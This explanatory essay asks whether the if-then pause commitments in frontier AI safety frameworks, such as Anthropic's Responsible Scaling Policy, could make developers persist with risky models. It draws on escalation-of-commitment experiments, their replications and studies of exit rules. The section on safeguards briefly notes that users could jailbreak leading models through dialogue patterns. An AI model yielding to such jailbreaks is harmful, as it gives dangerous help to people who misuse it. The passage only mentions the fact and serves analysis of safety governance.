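# Can precommitments in frontier safety frameworks trigger escalation of commitment?

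## What do AI safety frameworks promise, and what is escalation of commitment?

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Most frameworks centre on if-then commitments, which are promises of specific safeguards or delays if a model has a specific capability. The safeguards are measures against misuse or theft of the model, or harmful behaviour by it. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers followed with their own.

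Escalation of commitment is a concept from the psychology of management that long predates AI safety frameworks. It means continuing to invest in a course of action despite evidence that its expected future returns no longer justify the remaining cost or risk. Researchers have looked for it in business, politics, gambling and private life, mostly by asking people to make hypothetical investment decisions.

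An if-then commitment is a kind of precommitment, a choice made now that restricts one's later choices or attaches penalties to some of them. A developer that has promised to stop at a certain point might stop more readily when it gets there, but the promise might instead give it one more thing to defend and so make it persist. No study has tested either idea on AI companies, so the evidence has to come from experiments on other people, from other organisations that tried to bind themselves, and from what the AI companies have done since 2023.

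### How an if-then commitment works

A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank, sets out a commitment based on the fear that an AI model could do the job of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, allowing many more people to make them.

The developer starts by naming a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability that triggers the "then" part of the promise. In the primer, a model reaches the threshold if it can coach a malicious person, in conversation, to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, includes a similar threshold from Anthropic. Anthropic compares what people with a basic education in science or engineering could achieve with full access to the model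 against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes that they have money and up to a year, but no specialist training.

Next the developer runs evaluations to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. Ideally, testers would give one group of determined amateurs a laboratory and the model, give a control group only the laboratory, and count how many in each group built the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers either set laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which was the usual method in 2024. Answering questions is much easier than building the weapon, so a model that does badly is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may not have crossed it. Testers can also underrate a model by prompting it poorly, or overrate one that has memorised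 the answers. Some developers therefore leave a buffer and act when evaluations suggest that the threshold is near.

Once a model has the capability, the developer must put two safeguards in place. It may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents a determined user from extracting the advice. It must also secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse such requests. Both safeguards are hard to achieve. In 2024, users could still "jailbreak" leading models by using certain patterns of dialogue to get them to break their restrictions.

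If the safeguards are not ready, the developer should not release the model, or even store it, until they are. According to the primer, this would probably mean pausing development at the first warning signs. This part of the commitment is an exit rule, a condition set in advance that requires a developer to stop or pause a project. Developers must give up more to keep it than to keep any other part of the commitment.

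The early frameworks differed in how firmly they committed companies to halting work when safeguards fell short. Anthropic tied its promises to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards with higher levels for more dangerous capabilities. It said it would pause deployment and development as needed to stay within them. OpenAI graded its models by risk and ruled out further development of any model that still scored "critical" after safeguards. Google DeepMind left itself more room by allowing two responses if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. The company would either put the model on hold or add protocols, such as more precise early-warning tests.

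METR counted twelve developers with published frameworks by March 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Eight had stated conditions for halting deployment, seven had stated conditions for halting development, and only six had done both. Cohere, xAI and Nvidia had stated no conditions for halting either. Most of the commitments are voluntary. The developer writes the rule and in most cases judges for itself whether a model has triggered it. All twelve developers also had a process for updating their frameworks, and in 2026 Anthropic used its process to remove its commitment to pause. A framework may also contain an escape clause, which lets the developer relax a rule in stated circumstances, such as when a competitor moves ahead without equal safeguards.

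### When is going on a mistake?

Persistence is often right, and many good projects look bad halfway through. Persistence becomes escalation when the future costs of continuing outweigh the future returns, regardless of what has already been spent.

Suppose a developer has spent $4 billion on a new model. Finishing it will take another $1 billion, and the company now expects to earn only $0.6 billion from it. The $4 billion is a sunk cost, meaning money, time or effort that has already been spent and cannot be recovered. If the company stops, it loses $4 billion. If it finishes the model, it will have spent $5 billion and earned $0.6 billion, a loss of $4.4 billion. Stopping therefore saves $0.4 billion, and it would save the same amount if the company had already spent $40 billion or nothing.

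Stopping doesn't feel like a saving, because it turns the 4 billion from an investment into a loss that somebody has to answer for. The expected 0.6 billion is also seldom certain. It might be a one-in-ten chance of earning 6 billion. Going on then offers a 10 percent chance of finishing 1 billion ahead and a 90 percent chance of finishing 5 billion behind, while stopping means a certain loss of 4 billion. The gamble is a bad one on average, but it is the only way left to come out ahead. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* lists this greater willingness to take risks when facing losses among the known causes of escalation, along with personal responsibility for the first decision and a preference for the option first chosen.

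If the company instead expects to earn 1.5 billion by spending the last 1 billion, it should finish the model, even though the project as a whole will lose 3.5 billion and an outsider would see the company spending more money on a failure. Quitting would be the opposite error to escalation of commitment, and an exit rule with too low a threshold could cause it.

For AI, the calculation also includes the risk to other people. Suppose finishing a model costs 1 billion and earns 1.5 billion, but carries expected harm to the public worth 0.8 billion. The company would gain 0.5 billion by finishing, but counting the harm, there would be a net loss of 0.3 billion. Nobody can measure that harm with any confidence, so when a developer continues despite a warning, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is escalating its commitment or has estimated the harm differently.

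### Staw's experiment and its replications

Later research on escalation grew out of an experiment that the organisational psychologist Barry Staw published in 1976 as "Knee-deep in the big muddy". *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Staw had 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois make financial decisions for an imaginary company. Some students chose which of its two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would receive 10 million dollars, while others learned that another financial officer had already chosen. All of them then saw five further years of results, in which either the chosen division had returned to profit while the other sank deeper into loss, or the reverse. Finally, the students divided another 20 million dollars between the divisions, and Staw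 measured commitment by the amount they gave to the division chosen first.

The 119 students who had made the first choice themselves put 64.8 percent of the new money (about 13 million dollars) back into it after bad results, and 46.0 percent (about 9 million) after good results. Students who had inherited the choice showed less of this pattern. Researchers in this tradition explain the result by self-justification, which means that people defend an earlier choice to avoid admitting an error, either by investing more in it or by reading evidence in its favour.

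Staw's famous finding has replicated poorly. For *Escalation Bias*, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) adapted Staw's original materials, changing the subject from research spending to advertising and product design. They ran seven comparisons on 365 business students, all of whom had made the first choice themselves. In five of the seven, the students reinvested less after bad results than after good ones. *Escalation Bias* also cites an earlier replication by Singer and Singer, in which 96 people reinvested an average of 46 percent after bad results, far below Staw's figure.

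*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) was a second failure to replicate Staw's result. Polish speakers read a translation of Staw's text. By coincidence, this analysis also included 365 people, a sample about 50% larger than Staw's. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing better, and whether they had made the first choice made no detectable difference. However, the study did not ask participants who had made the first choice to justify it briefly, as Staw had asked his students to do. A theory of self-justification gives some reason to think that this step matters.

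Dhanda and colleagues followed the original experiment more closely, with 400 participants from an online labour market, and report partial support. After bad results, people who had made the first choice reinvested an average of 8.41 million dollars, while people who had inherited it reinvested 6.99 million. After good results, the averages were 11.49 million and 9.02 million. Responsibility raised the sums, as Staw's theory predicts, but by more after success than after failure. This looks more like a general preference for one's own choice than the defence of a mistake. Responsible people also reinvested less after failure than after success, the reverse of what Staw found.

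| Study | Sample | Put back after bad results | Put back after good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staw (1976) | 119 students | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 365 students, average of seven comparisons | 54.1% | 55.2% |
| Dhanda and colleagues | Responsible group, from 400 online participants | 42.1% | 57.5% |

*Share of the 20 million dollars that people responsible for the first choice gave to it again.*

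Other replication attempts had mixed results. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, retested the idea under the standard protocols of experimental economics. Their participants reacted differently to bad news when they had made the investment themselves and the news meant a financial loss. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* page, part of an online atlas of replications, lists another mixed result from a 2022 experiment.

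Research on the wider sunk-cost effect is just as uneven. Białek and colleagues cite one successful recent replication, by Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, and one study, by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, in which the same people showed the effect in hypothetical scenarios and its reverse in a behavioural task. The published record as a whole supports escalation more strongly than these re-tests do. Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles pooled much of that record in a 2012 meta-analysis of the conditions that lead to escalation. But the results of a meta-analysis depend on the methods of the studies in it, and most studies of escalation have used hypothetical scenarios.

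Armstrong and colleagues object that Staw's students lacked the information to work out which division would earn more from the next 20 million, and that either choice was defensible. More replications would not answer this objection. In one of the 1993 experiments, 78 of 127 participants said they wanted more information. Even Staw's original figures therefore show only that people treat failing and succeeding projects differently. They leave open whether anyone made a mistake, so they do not demonstrate escalation by the strict definition.

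This is weak evidence about how AI developers would behave. Staw's students spent imaginary money in a single short session, with no rivals or investors and, most importantly, no rule for when to stop. Real money and reputations might strengthen the pull of an earlier choice, while boards and rival managers might weaken it. Still, the replications show that escalation is not a law of human behaviour that must apply to any company with large sunk costs.

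### Two hypotheses

A developer with a safety framework has made two kinds of commitment that can conflict. It is committed to its development programme, the continuing effort to train and release more capable models. Each safety rule in the framework is a separate commitment, meant to restrain that programme.

One hypothesis is that the rule works as an exit rule should, because the company sets the threshold before it has spent the money and before anyone's standing depends on a particular model. When a worrying evaluation arrives, staff only have to compare the result with the threshold, rather than argue about whether the last 4 billion was wasted. If this is right, developers with clear thresholds should delay models sooner than developers without them, and should not change the thresholds as their models approach them.

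The opposing hypothesis is that the commitment makes the developer more determined to continue. A company that publishes a framework tells its staff, its investors and the public that it can build dangerous models responsibly if it meets certain conditions. If it stopped, it would be conceding that it cannot meet them. So it spends more on safeguards, interprets borderline evaluations generously or rewrites the conditions. The spending alone would be weak evidence of escalation, since the commitment calls for better safeguards. It becomes escalation only if the company continues after evidence that the safeguards will not be good enough. If this hypothesis is right, companies should rarely pause even when models reach the frameworks' thresholds, and they should loosen their rules as their investment grows.

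## How could a promise to stop make a developer more likely to continue?

A developer with a safety framework can escalate its commitment to its development programme or to a safety rule. The same decision can look like both an escalation of commitment to the programme and a sensible retreat from a bad rule.

Suppose a developer has promised not to train its next model until it can protect the weights from a foreign intelligence service. Two years later the protection is far from ready, and the company drops the promise and starts training. The company has escalated its commitment to the programme if the model's expected returns no longer justify its remaining cost and risk, including the risk to the public. Otherwise, it has broken its promise but not escalated its commitment.

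A company that keeps the promise can also escalate its commitment, in this case to the rule itself. It might go on paying for a security system that its own engineers think will never keep out a determined state, because the people who wrote the rule don't want to admit that they promised the impossible. But a rule isn't unworkable just because it is expensive. A six-month delay may cost a company a lot of money and still be worth it to everyone else.

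Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026 fits either description. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, describes three options the company had. It could keep the commitment and pause if safeguards fell short, which by its own account would mean falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause when the time came. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. Williams and Freund favor the third option because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises a company won't keep. On this view, the rule was the failing course of action. A critic could answer that a company escalating its programme would also remove a rule that stood in the way. Deciding between these readings would require knowing whether Anthropic's next models were worth their risk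 to the public.

### Pressures that could keep a programme going

Pressure to keep developing could begin when executives publish the framework, because doing so puts their own judgement on record. If a later evaluation goes badly, self-justification theory predicts that they will look for reasons to continue.

They may also be right that outsiders admire persistence. In *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021), 429 American adults read about a chief executive who had completed 90 percent of a product when a competitor launched a better one. Participants rated the executive higher for integrity and benevolence for finishing the product than for cutting the company's losses. In a second experiment, 602 people could send money to a stranger who had faced the same choice. On average, they sent 60 percent of their money to strangers who had persisted and 47 percent to those who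 had quit.

In a third experiment, with 1,589 people, believing that nobody would see their choice made no detectable difference to how likely participants were to persist. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have already absorbed how others would judge them. The executive in the scenario had made no promise to stop, so these experiments don't show whether observers who value consistency would trust an AI developer more for finishing its model or for keeping its safety promise.

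Work on safeguards also creates pressure to continue. Staff can easily start to take an if-then commitment to mean that the next model may go ahead once the safeguards are ready. A team that has spent a year building a filter for questions about weapons will tend to see the finished filter as permission to proceed, even if new evidence suggests that it won't be enough.

The consumer researchers Fishbach and Dhar propose that someone who opens a savings account may feel they have made progress on saving and become more willing to spend on indulgences. The same act can have the opposite effect if the person sees it as a sign that they are committed to saving. A developer could likewise treat finished safeguards as progress that frees it to take new risks, or as a reminder of what it has promised. The theory concerns individual consumers, so it can only suggest what to look for in a company.

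Safeguards also cost money. If a developer has spent $4 billion on a model and another $0.5 billion on safeguards for it, stopping appears to waste $4.5 billion. Some of the safeguards may be useful for other models, but spending on the rest adds to the sunk cost of the programme that the rule was meant to restrain.

Field evidence suggests that sunk costs influence companies as well as students. UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms' investment decisions* reports research by Guenzel on corporate acquisitions. When a buyer pays in its own shares, a change in its share price between the announcement and completion of a deal can alter what the acquisition costs. Guenzel found that attachment to such costs reduced the rate at which firms later sold the acquired businesses by 8 to 9 percent. The effect did not appear in deals that fixed the price in dollars. This is better evidence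 about real firms than a hypothetical investment task, though an acquired business doesn't put outsiders at risk as a dangerous model might.

Even so, it's easy to mistake other motives for attachment to past spending. Ting (2009), in *The Effect of Goal Distance on Goal Value and Escalation of Commitment*, points out that people who have spent more are usually also closer to their goal. A developer that has paid for nine-tenths of its safeguards may sensibly carry on because it has only a tenth left to pay for.

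Staff who hope to continue can also interpret evaluation results in their favor without lying. Tests of dangerous capabilities have real flaws, and staff can point to them when a model scores worryingly high but ignore them when the result is reassuring. In an article for the University of Delaware, management researcher Dustin Sleesman describes an extreme case of interpreting evidence hopefully. A hospital in England, whose culture strongly emphasized optimism, kept up unsafe practices for more than a decade despite patients' complaints, rising mortality and outside investigations. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's 2026 policy, has described pressure on risk assessments inside an AI company.

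An ambiguous threshold makes such readings easier. One of Anthropic's earlier thresholds was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It may be unclear whether a model that does most of that work but fails at some of it has crossed the threshold. The developer can order another test and keep developing in the meantime, without deciding to ignore the rule.

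Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) tested how ambiguous feedback affects escalation. Participants had several chances to put money into marketing a software product. Some first received clear feedback and others received ambiguous feedback, and then everyone received bad news. Only those who had received ambiguous feedback escalated their spending. The experiment is closely relevant here because evaluations of AI models are often ambiguous, although its participants had not set a threshold that they then had to defend.

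### How an exit rule could push the other way

A public limit also creates pressure to stop. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* (Jackson et al., 2018) lists publicly stated stopping points among the forces that push a decision maker towards giving up, along with aversion to further losses and fear of seeming wasteful. Once a company publishes a threshold, journalists, regulators and its own staff can ask whether a model has crossed it.

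Williams and Freund think that Anthropic's old pause commitment had some of this force. It made deploying a model without adequate safeguards riskier for the company's reputation, because doing so would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. A pause would also have credibly signaled that the company took the danger seriously. But they thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so the force was probably too weak.

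An exit rule can also let a manager halt a project without seeming to admit a mistake, because the manager can say that the company is keeping its word. A junior employee with doubts can point to a rule that the executives have already accepted. Dorison and colleagues argue that organisations need conditions in which people can abandon a project without losing others' trust, and an exit rule might create them. For this to work, the threshold has to be clear enough that colleagues can't easily dispute whether the model has crossed it.

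### Which causes of escalation have support?

Most of these mechanisms correspond to factors in a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, which covered more than 160 studies. Jackson and colleagues cite it as strong evidence that escalation increases with the money and time already spent. Escalation was also greater when decision makers were more confident, more expert or more responsible for the first choice, and when the project was closer to completion. A threat to the decision maker's ego was among the strongest drivers.

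Several of these conditions hold at an AI company. Its leaders are experts who chose the programme and have spent heavily on it. In the meta-analysis, escalation was also greater under uncertainty and smaller when decision-makers had information about other uses for the money. To guard against escalation, a developer could therefore consider at each threshold how else it could spend the money needed to continue.

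The meta-analysis gives less support to the idea that publicity drives escalation. Public evaluation of a decision and resistance from other people both had little effect. Among the social factors, group cohesion mattered most. If this holds for AI companies, a close-knit team that believes in its mission may be a greater danger than a published promise. But the studies dealt mainly with features of projects and the psychology of individuals. Relatively few examined social pressures or organisational structure, the factors most specific to the question about AI companies.

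Later work weakens the case for personal responsibility as a cause of escalation. When Dhanda and colleagues repeated Staw's experiment, they found a moderate effect, about 0.4 standard deviations, that was not specific to failure. They also asked 568 Americans to imagine a ten-dollar bet on whether a bus would arrive soon, but failed to reproduce an earlier finding that people stuck to such a bet more if they had made it themselves. According to *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, almost no experiments have tested responsibility with real consequences. Self-justification is therefore a plausible but poorly established account of what an AI executive might do.

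### When does it pay to declare that a model has crossed a threshold?

A rule can discourage a company from stopping even if nobody there is defending an old decision. For example, a developer with ambiguous evaluation results may have to decide whether to declare that its model has crossed a threshold.

Declaring costs D, which covers the delay and the extra safeguards. If the developer says nothing and the model turns out to be safe, it pays nothing. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer bears a loss L from the resulting incident and a penalty F for having failed to declare. Let p be the developer's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous. Staying silent then has an expected cost of p × (L + F), so a developer that wants to keep its own costs down will declare when

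p × (L + F) > D, or p > D / (L + F).

As an invented example, let L be 10 and F be 0. If declaring costs 1, the developer declares once it thinks the chance of danger is above 0.1. Now suppose a stronger rule demands much better safeguards, so that declaring costs 6. The cut-off rises to 0.6. A developer that puts the chance of danger at 0.55 will then not declare, even though it thinks its model is more likely dangerous than safe. A penalty of 5 lowers the cut-off to 6/15, or 0.4, and returning it to 0.1 would take a penalty of 50.

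So a stricter required response can lead a developer to admit less often that a model has reached the threshold for it. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for the 2026 change. According to Williams and Freund, it argued that the prospect of costly safeguards, or even a pause, had given it an incentive not to declare that its models had reached higher thresholds, which could give a misleading picture of the risk. Bank officers have similarly avoided a step that would have triggered closer monitoring of their loans.

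An escape clause doesn't remove the incentive. It lets the developer declare the danger and continue if it can argue that its model adds little to the risk competitors already create. Williams and Freund warn that the developer would then have a reason to make this argument even when it was false.

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which it can call the risk unacceptably high and still proceed. Because this admission no longer obliges the company to stop, it is easier to make, but it may also no longer protect anyone. Williams and Freund also expect such a report to provoke less reaction than deploying despite a commitment to pause would have.

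The formula does not include past spending, so silence that follows from this calculation is not evidence of self-justification. That silence may still let a programme continue when the risk to the public outweighs the benefits, because L includes only the developer's losses. If outsiders would also lose 50 in an incident, a developer that counted everyone's losses would declare at 6/60, or 0.1.

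Self-justification could lower the developer's estimate of p. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.5 but hopeful staff settle on 0.35, they will not declare when the cut-off is 0.4. The calculation also assumes that the developer has an estimate, although in practice the developer decides how hard to look for danger. It treats a company as a single decision maker facing a single choice, and assumes that declaring prevents the whole loss and that outsiders always discover a failure to declare. If they discovered only one failure in five, a penalty of 5 would lower the cut-off only from 0.6 to about 0.55. D can also change, because a developer that builds its safeguards early has less left to pay when it declares. Money already spent on compliance may therefore make a company more willing to admit that a model is dangerous.

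Feng, Taylor, Westerfield and Zhang (2022) analyse a related problem, in which a contractor can hide shirking by inventing setbacks or delaying reports of real ones. In their mathematical model, the sponsor gets honest reports by setting a soft deadline and paying a reward for completion. After a late setback, the sponsor cancels or extends the project at random. The sponsor can set these terms for the contractor. Voluntary frameworks are weaker because an AI developer mostly writes its own rule, reports on itself and decides whether to grant itself more time.

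### Explanations that need no escalation

A company may also continue because continuing is reasonable. In *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action*, Bowen (1987) examined the choices that researchers had been calling escalation. Bowen's decision dilemma theory holds that people who persist often get ambiguous feedback about whether they are failing, so an observer who already knows the outcome may wrongly call their choice an error. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger took their results as support for this theory because their participants escalated only after ambiguous feedback.

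Bowen took this argument further in later work. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988), in *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, simulated repeated investment and found that spending ran past the point where benefits equal costs, although nobody in the simulation made a decision error. Bowen's *Contrasting Perspectives on Rationality and the Analysis of Performance Outcomes* discusses the criticism that findings of managerial error may be artefacts of the analysts' own assumptions. Feng and colleagues' model of contractors and setbacks similarly implies that a well-run project can go far over schedule and still be cancelled.

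This is a serious objection to calling any missed pause an escalation. It is weaker when the developer itself keeps the evidence ambiguous, for example by putting off a decisive test. It also doesn't settle who should bear the uncertainty. A software company risking its own money may be reasonable to continue until the evidence is clear, but the same choice may be unreasonable for a developer whose mistake could kill other people.

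Competition is another possible explanation. If a rival will release a similar model anyway, a developer that pauses loses its position and may do little for the public. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that a pause could let less responsible developers take the lead and leave the world less safe. A close rival raises D in the formula. This pressure doesn't depend on attachment to past spending, so a newly appointed chief executive would face it too. Companies can also use competition as an excuse, so it matters whether a company's willingness to delay really changes with its lead.

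Finally, developers may have learned something since they wrote the early frameworks. They had little experience of the capabilities or the safeguards then, so some of the rules were bound to be wrong. Anthropic now considers it too rigid to specify safeguards for capabilities well beyond those of current models. Williams and Freund also expect frameworks to need revision as capabilities and risks grow. But if developers are really learning, they should sometimes make a rule stricter, and they should be able to name the evidence that changed their minds.

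Most of these explanations are consistent with a company seldom pausing and sometimes loosening its rules, so we can't tell them apart by counting pauses and revisions. They differ more in their predictions about when a company changes course and what prompts the change.

| Explanation | What we should observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The exit rule works | Developers with clear thresholds declare sooner and delay more than those without; thresholds stay put as models approach them | Developers move thresholds shortly before a release |
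| The promise feeds escalation of the programme | After a public promise, leaders read borderline results more favourably, especially if they wrote the framework or have spent heavily on safeguards | Leaders with no part in the earlier decisions choose the same |
| The developer escalates its commitment to the rule | It keeps paying for a safeguard after good evidence that the safeguard won't reduce the risk | It replaces failed safeguards promptly |
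| Declaring costs too much | Declarations become rarer or later as the required safeguards become more expensive, whatever the company has already spent | Cheaper requirements or higher penalties make no difference |
| Persistence is rational under uncertainty | Developers continue while the evidence is mixed and stop when it becomes clear | They continue after clear evidence, or avoid tests that would supply it |
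| Competition drives the decision | Delays shrink when rivals are close and lengthen when the developer has a comfortable lead | A developer with a wide lead loosens its rules just as readily |
| Developers are learning | Rules become stricter in some places and looser in others, and each change follows new evidence | Nearly every change makes the next release easier |

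## Do limits set in advance make people quit sooner in experiments?

People who set a limit in advance quit a failing project sooner in some experiments, but in others they ignored or moved the limit. These studies are more directly relevant to exit rules than general research on escalation is, because many participants had a stopping point they could keep or break.

### Targets, stopping rules and hurdle rates

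A minimum target is a simple exit rule: if results fall below a stated level, the manager changes the policy. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared minimum targets with other ways of getting people to respond to bad news about a losing project. Setting a minimum target was one of the three most effective methods. The other two were making a bad outcome less threatening to the decision maker and judging people on how they reached a decision instead of on its results.

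One of those three results, the effect of judging people on their process versus their outcomes, has since failed to replicate. FORRT lists a 2021 study in which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues could not reproduce it, either with materials as close as possible to the original or with a stronger version. FORRT lists no attempt to replicate the result on minimum targets.

A minimum target also differs from a capability threshold because people miss a target when their project is going badly, whereas a model crosses a capability threshold when it has become good at something. The skill that makes the model dangerous, such as solving problems in a biology laboratory, may be one that customers want, so the developer may have to stop when its programme looks like a commercial success. Experiments on failing projects don't test that situation.

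*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) asked senior executives to decide whether to withdraw a new product after a failed launch. The executives showed a strong bias towards carrying on. The study tested five ways to reduce this bias. Better information did little, and so did having the executives commit at launch to stopping rules they had written themselves. Bringing in a new decision maker for the decision to stop or continue worked best, followed closely by committing the executives at launch to a ready-made rule. Neither method removed the bias completely.

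This is discouraging for AI companies, because safety frameworks most resemble the self-written rule. The new decision maker's success fits self-justification theory, since a newcomer has no earlier choice to defend. It fits equally well with the general preference for one's own choice that Dhanda and colleagues found.

Cheng and colleagues (2003), in *The effects of hurdle rates on the level of escalation of commitment*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about who should set the rule. A hurdle rate is the minimum return a project must offer to qualify for funding. In their experiment, some managers set their own rate, some received one from the organisation, and some had none. Those who set their own escalated significantly less. A rate from the organisation did not have this effect, although the researchers had expected it to.

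The managers who chose their own rates set them above the average return on their existing investments, so they may have quit sooner because the rates were high rather than because they had chosen them. High rates can also rule out projects that would have been profitable.

The two experiments also used different kinds of rule. A stopping rule determines what an executive should do once the figures are in, whereas a hurdle rate leaves room for judgement about what the project will return, so a manager who wants to continue can make an optimistic forecast. Perhaps people are more willing to do this to meet a hurdle rate someone else set than one they set themselves. This is a guess, but it would reconcile the two results.

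A safety framework can be a self-set rule for the executives who wrote it and a rule from the organisation for a team that joins three years later to train a new model. If Boulding and colleagues are right, the executives are more likely to disregard it, while the results of Cheng and colleagues suggest that the newer team is.

Budgets are another form of advance limit. *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action* (Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2007) cites earlier work on financial budgets (Heath, 1995; Tan and Yates, 2002) as a sign that people can resist escalation by deciding beforehand when to stop. But a budget can also make people stop too early, because it caps total spending regardless of what further spending would earn. A developer that has spent $4 billion and needs another $1 billion to earn $1.5 billion should finish its model, but a $4.5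 billion limit would prevent that and cost it a $0.5 billion gain. A capability threshold doesn't have this fault, because it depends on what the model can do and not on past spending, though a developer can still set it at the wrong level.

### If-then plans in psychology

Psychologists call their version of an if-then commitment an implementation intention. This plan links a particular situation to a particular response, such as "if it rains, I'll take the bus". A goal intention states only what the person wants to achieve. According to the theory, someone who has rehearsed the link responds almost automatically when the situation arises, without deliberating again.

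Henderson and colleagues tested such plans on 183 people at the University of Hamburg, who believed they were taking a test of general knowledge. Each person chose one of three strategies, which differed in how many questions appeared on the screen at once, and then explained the choice to the experimenter in writing, a step that earlier research had shown makes people cling to their choice. The first group then began the test. The second group first repeated to themselves the goal of working only with the best strategy. The third group repeated the goal and a plan to switch strategies if they got disappointing feedback. The fourth group repeated the goal and a plan to think about how the strategy had been going if they got such feedback.

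The feedback was false. After 20 screens, every participant was told they had done only moderately well on the first ten. Half had seen their results improve sharply over the second ten, and the other half had seen them collapse. They could then switch strategies or carry on.

| Plan before the test | Switched after a decline | Switched after an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% |
| Goal only | 39% | 36% |
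| Goal and plan to switch | 58% | 57% |
| Goal and plan to reflect | 70% | 35% |

*Share of participants who changed strategy after disappointing feedback, in groups of 22 to 24 people.*

The goal on its own made almost no difference. The odds of switching were about two and a half times as high for people who had planned to switch as for people with no plan, and it made little difference whether their results had since improved. People who had planned to reflect switched often when their results were getting worse, but behaved much like people with no plan when their results were getting better.

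The groups were small, and after a decline only four or five more people out of 23 switched in the group that had planned to than in the group with no plan. The strategies had no effect on the results, so switching was not the right answer. The experiment therefore shows that a plan can get people to give up a choice, but not that it improves their judgement about when to do so. People who had planned to switch did so even when the bad news was out of date. A developer could face a similar problem if it improved its safeguards after the evaluation that triggered the rule.

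In a second experiment, 48 people at New York University imagined commuting to a new job by bus, train or car. They kept arriving late, and eventually their boss complained. Each person had planned either to switch to another way of travelling or to reflect. They then rated how likely they were to switch on a seven-point scale, and half had only five and a half seconds to answer. People with a plan to switch averaged 4.50 without time pressure and 6.67 with it. People with a plan to reflect averaged 4.58 without time pressure and 4.08 with it, which is not a statistically significant difference. Each condition had only 12 people. There was also no group without a plan, so the experiment can't show how either plan compares with having none.

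Some safety frameworks resemble the plan to switch, and others resemble the plan to reflect. Anthropic originally promised a specific action, a pause, while Google DeepMind left itself a choice of two responses and so must think again when the time comes. If the Hamburg result applied to AI developers, those with reflective rules would consider recent evidence and continue when it looked good. That is sensible if the evidence is reliable, but a developer produces much of the evidence about its own models, and may do so as a release date approaches.

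Companies usually make such decisions in groups. In *Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups* (Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer, 2015), 39 groups of three students each played a city council committee that was building a kindergarten. In each of three rounds, the group read news about the project, discussed it and agreed on how much of the available budget to invest. The news contained four points in favour of the project in the first round, two for and two against in the second, and one for and three against in the third, including oil contamination in the sandbox. The project needed at least half of the budget in each round to continue as planned.

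All 39 groups told themselves to judge the project as neutral observers who were not responsible for earlier decisions. Eighteen of them phrased this as an if-then plan to take that view whenever they were about to make an investment decision. Those 18 groups invested less after the first round, while the others kept their investment high.

A second experiment, with 46 groups, added control groups with no goal or plan, and everyone was told that investing less would only slow the project down. Groups with a plan held their spending steady, while the others spent more in the later rounds than in the first. In the final round, groups with a plan invested less than the control groups. They also invested less than groups with only a goal, but that difference was not statistically significant.

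The groups without a plan had noticed the bad news. On average, groups of every kind thought it less reasonable to continue in the last round (5.56 on a seven-point scale) than in the first (6.02), but those without a plan spent more anyway. A worrying evaluation may therefore not be enough to change a company's behaviour.

However, no group invested less than half of the budget, so none slowed or abandoned the kindergarten project. Wieber and colleagues defend this as reasonable because nothing in the scenario meant that the project was doomed. The plan restrained spending on a doubtful project, but whether it would have helped people leave a hopeless one remains unclear. The plan also did not specify a level at which to stop. It asked people to imagine being newcomers, so it is more like Boulding and colleagues' new decision maker than a capability threshold.

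A framework's if-then commitment partly resembles these plans, since both name the situation beforehand and replace a general good intention with a specific response. A developer that promises only to take appropriate precautions has something like a goal intention, which made no difference in Hamburg.

But psychologists explain the success of these plans by a habit-like link in memory, which the participants had formed earlier in the same session. The participants also saw feedback they could hardly miss and could change strategy with one click. A developer's model may near a threshold years after the rule was written, and the people who wrote it may have left by then. The developer has to infer from imperfect evaluations whether the model has the capability, and following the rule may mean building safeguards that don't yet exist or giving up months of revenue. Its managers, lawyers and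 investors will have plenty of time to argue about what the rule meant. If the plans work because people act on them without deliberating, the effect may not survive weeks of deliberation in a company.

### Limits that people can move

A developer that doesn't like what its rule requires can also rewrite the rule. The best evidence on how people treat limits they are free to move comes from currency traders. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) examined the records of 187,521 customers of an online broker between June 2013 and August 2015. Most of the trades were bets on exchange rates with borrowed money, and half lasted less than about four hours.

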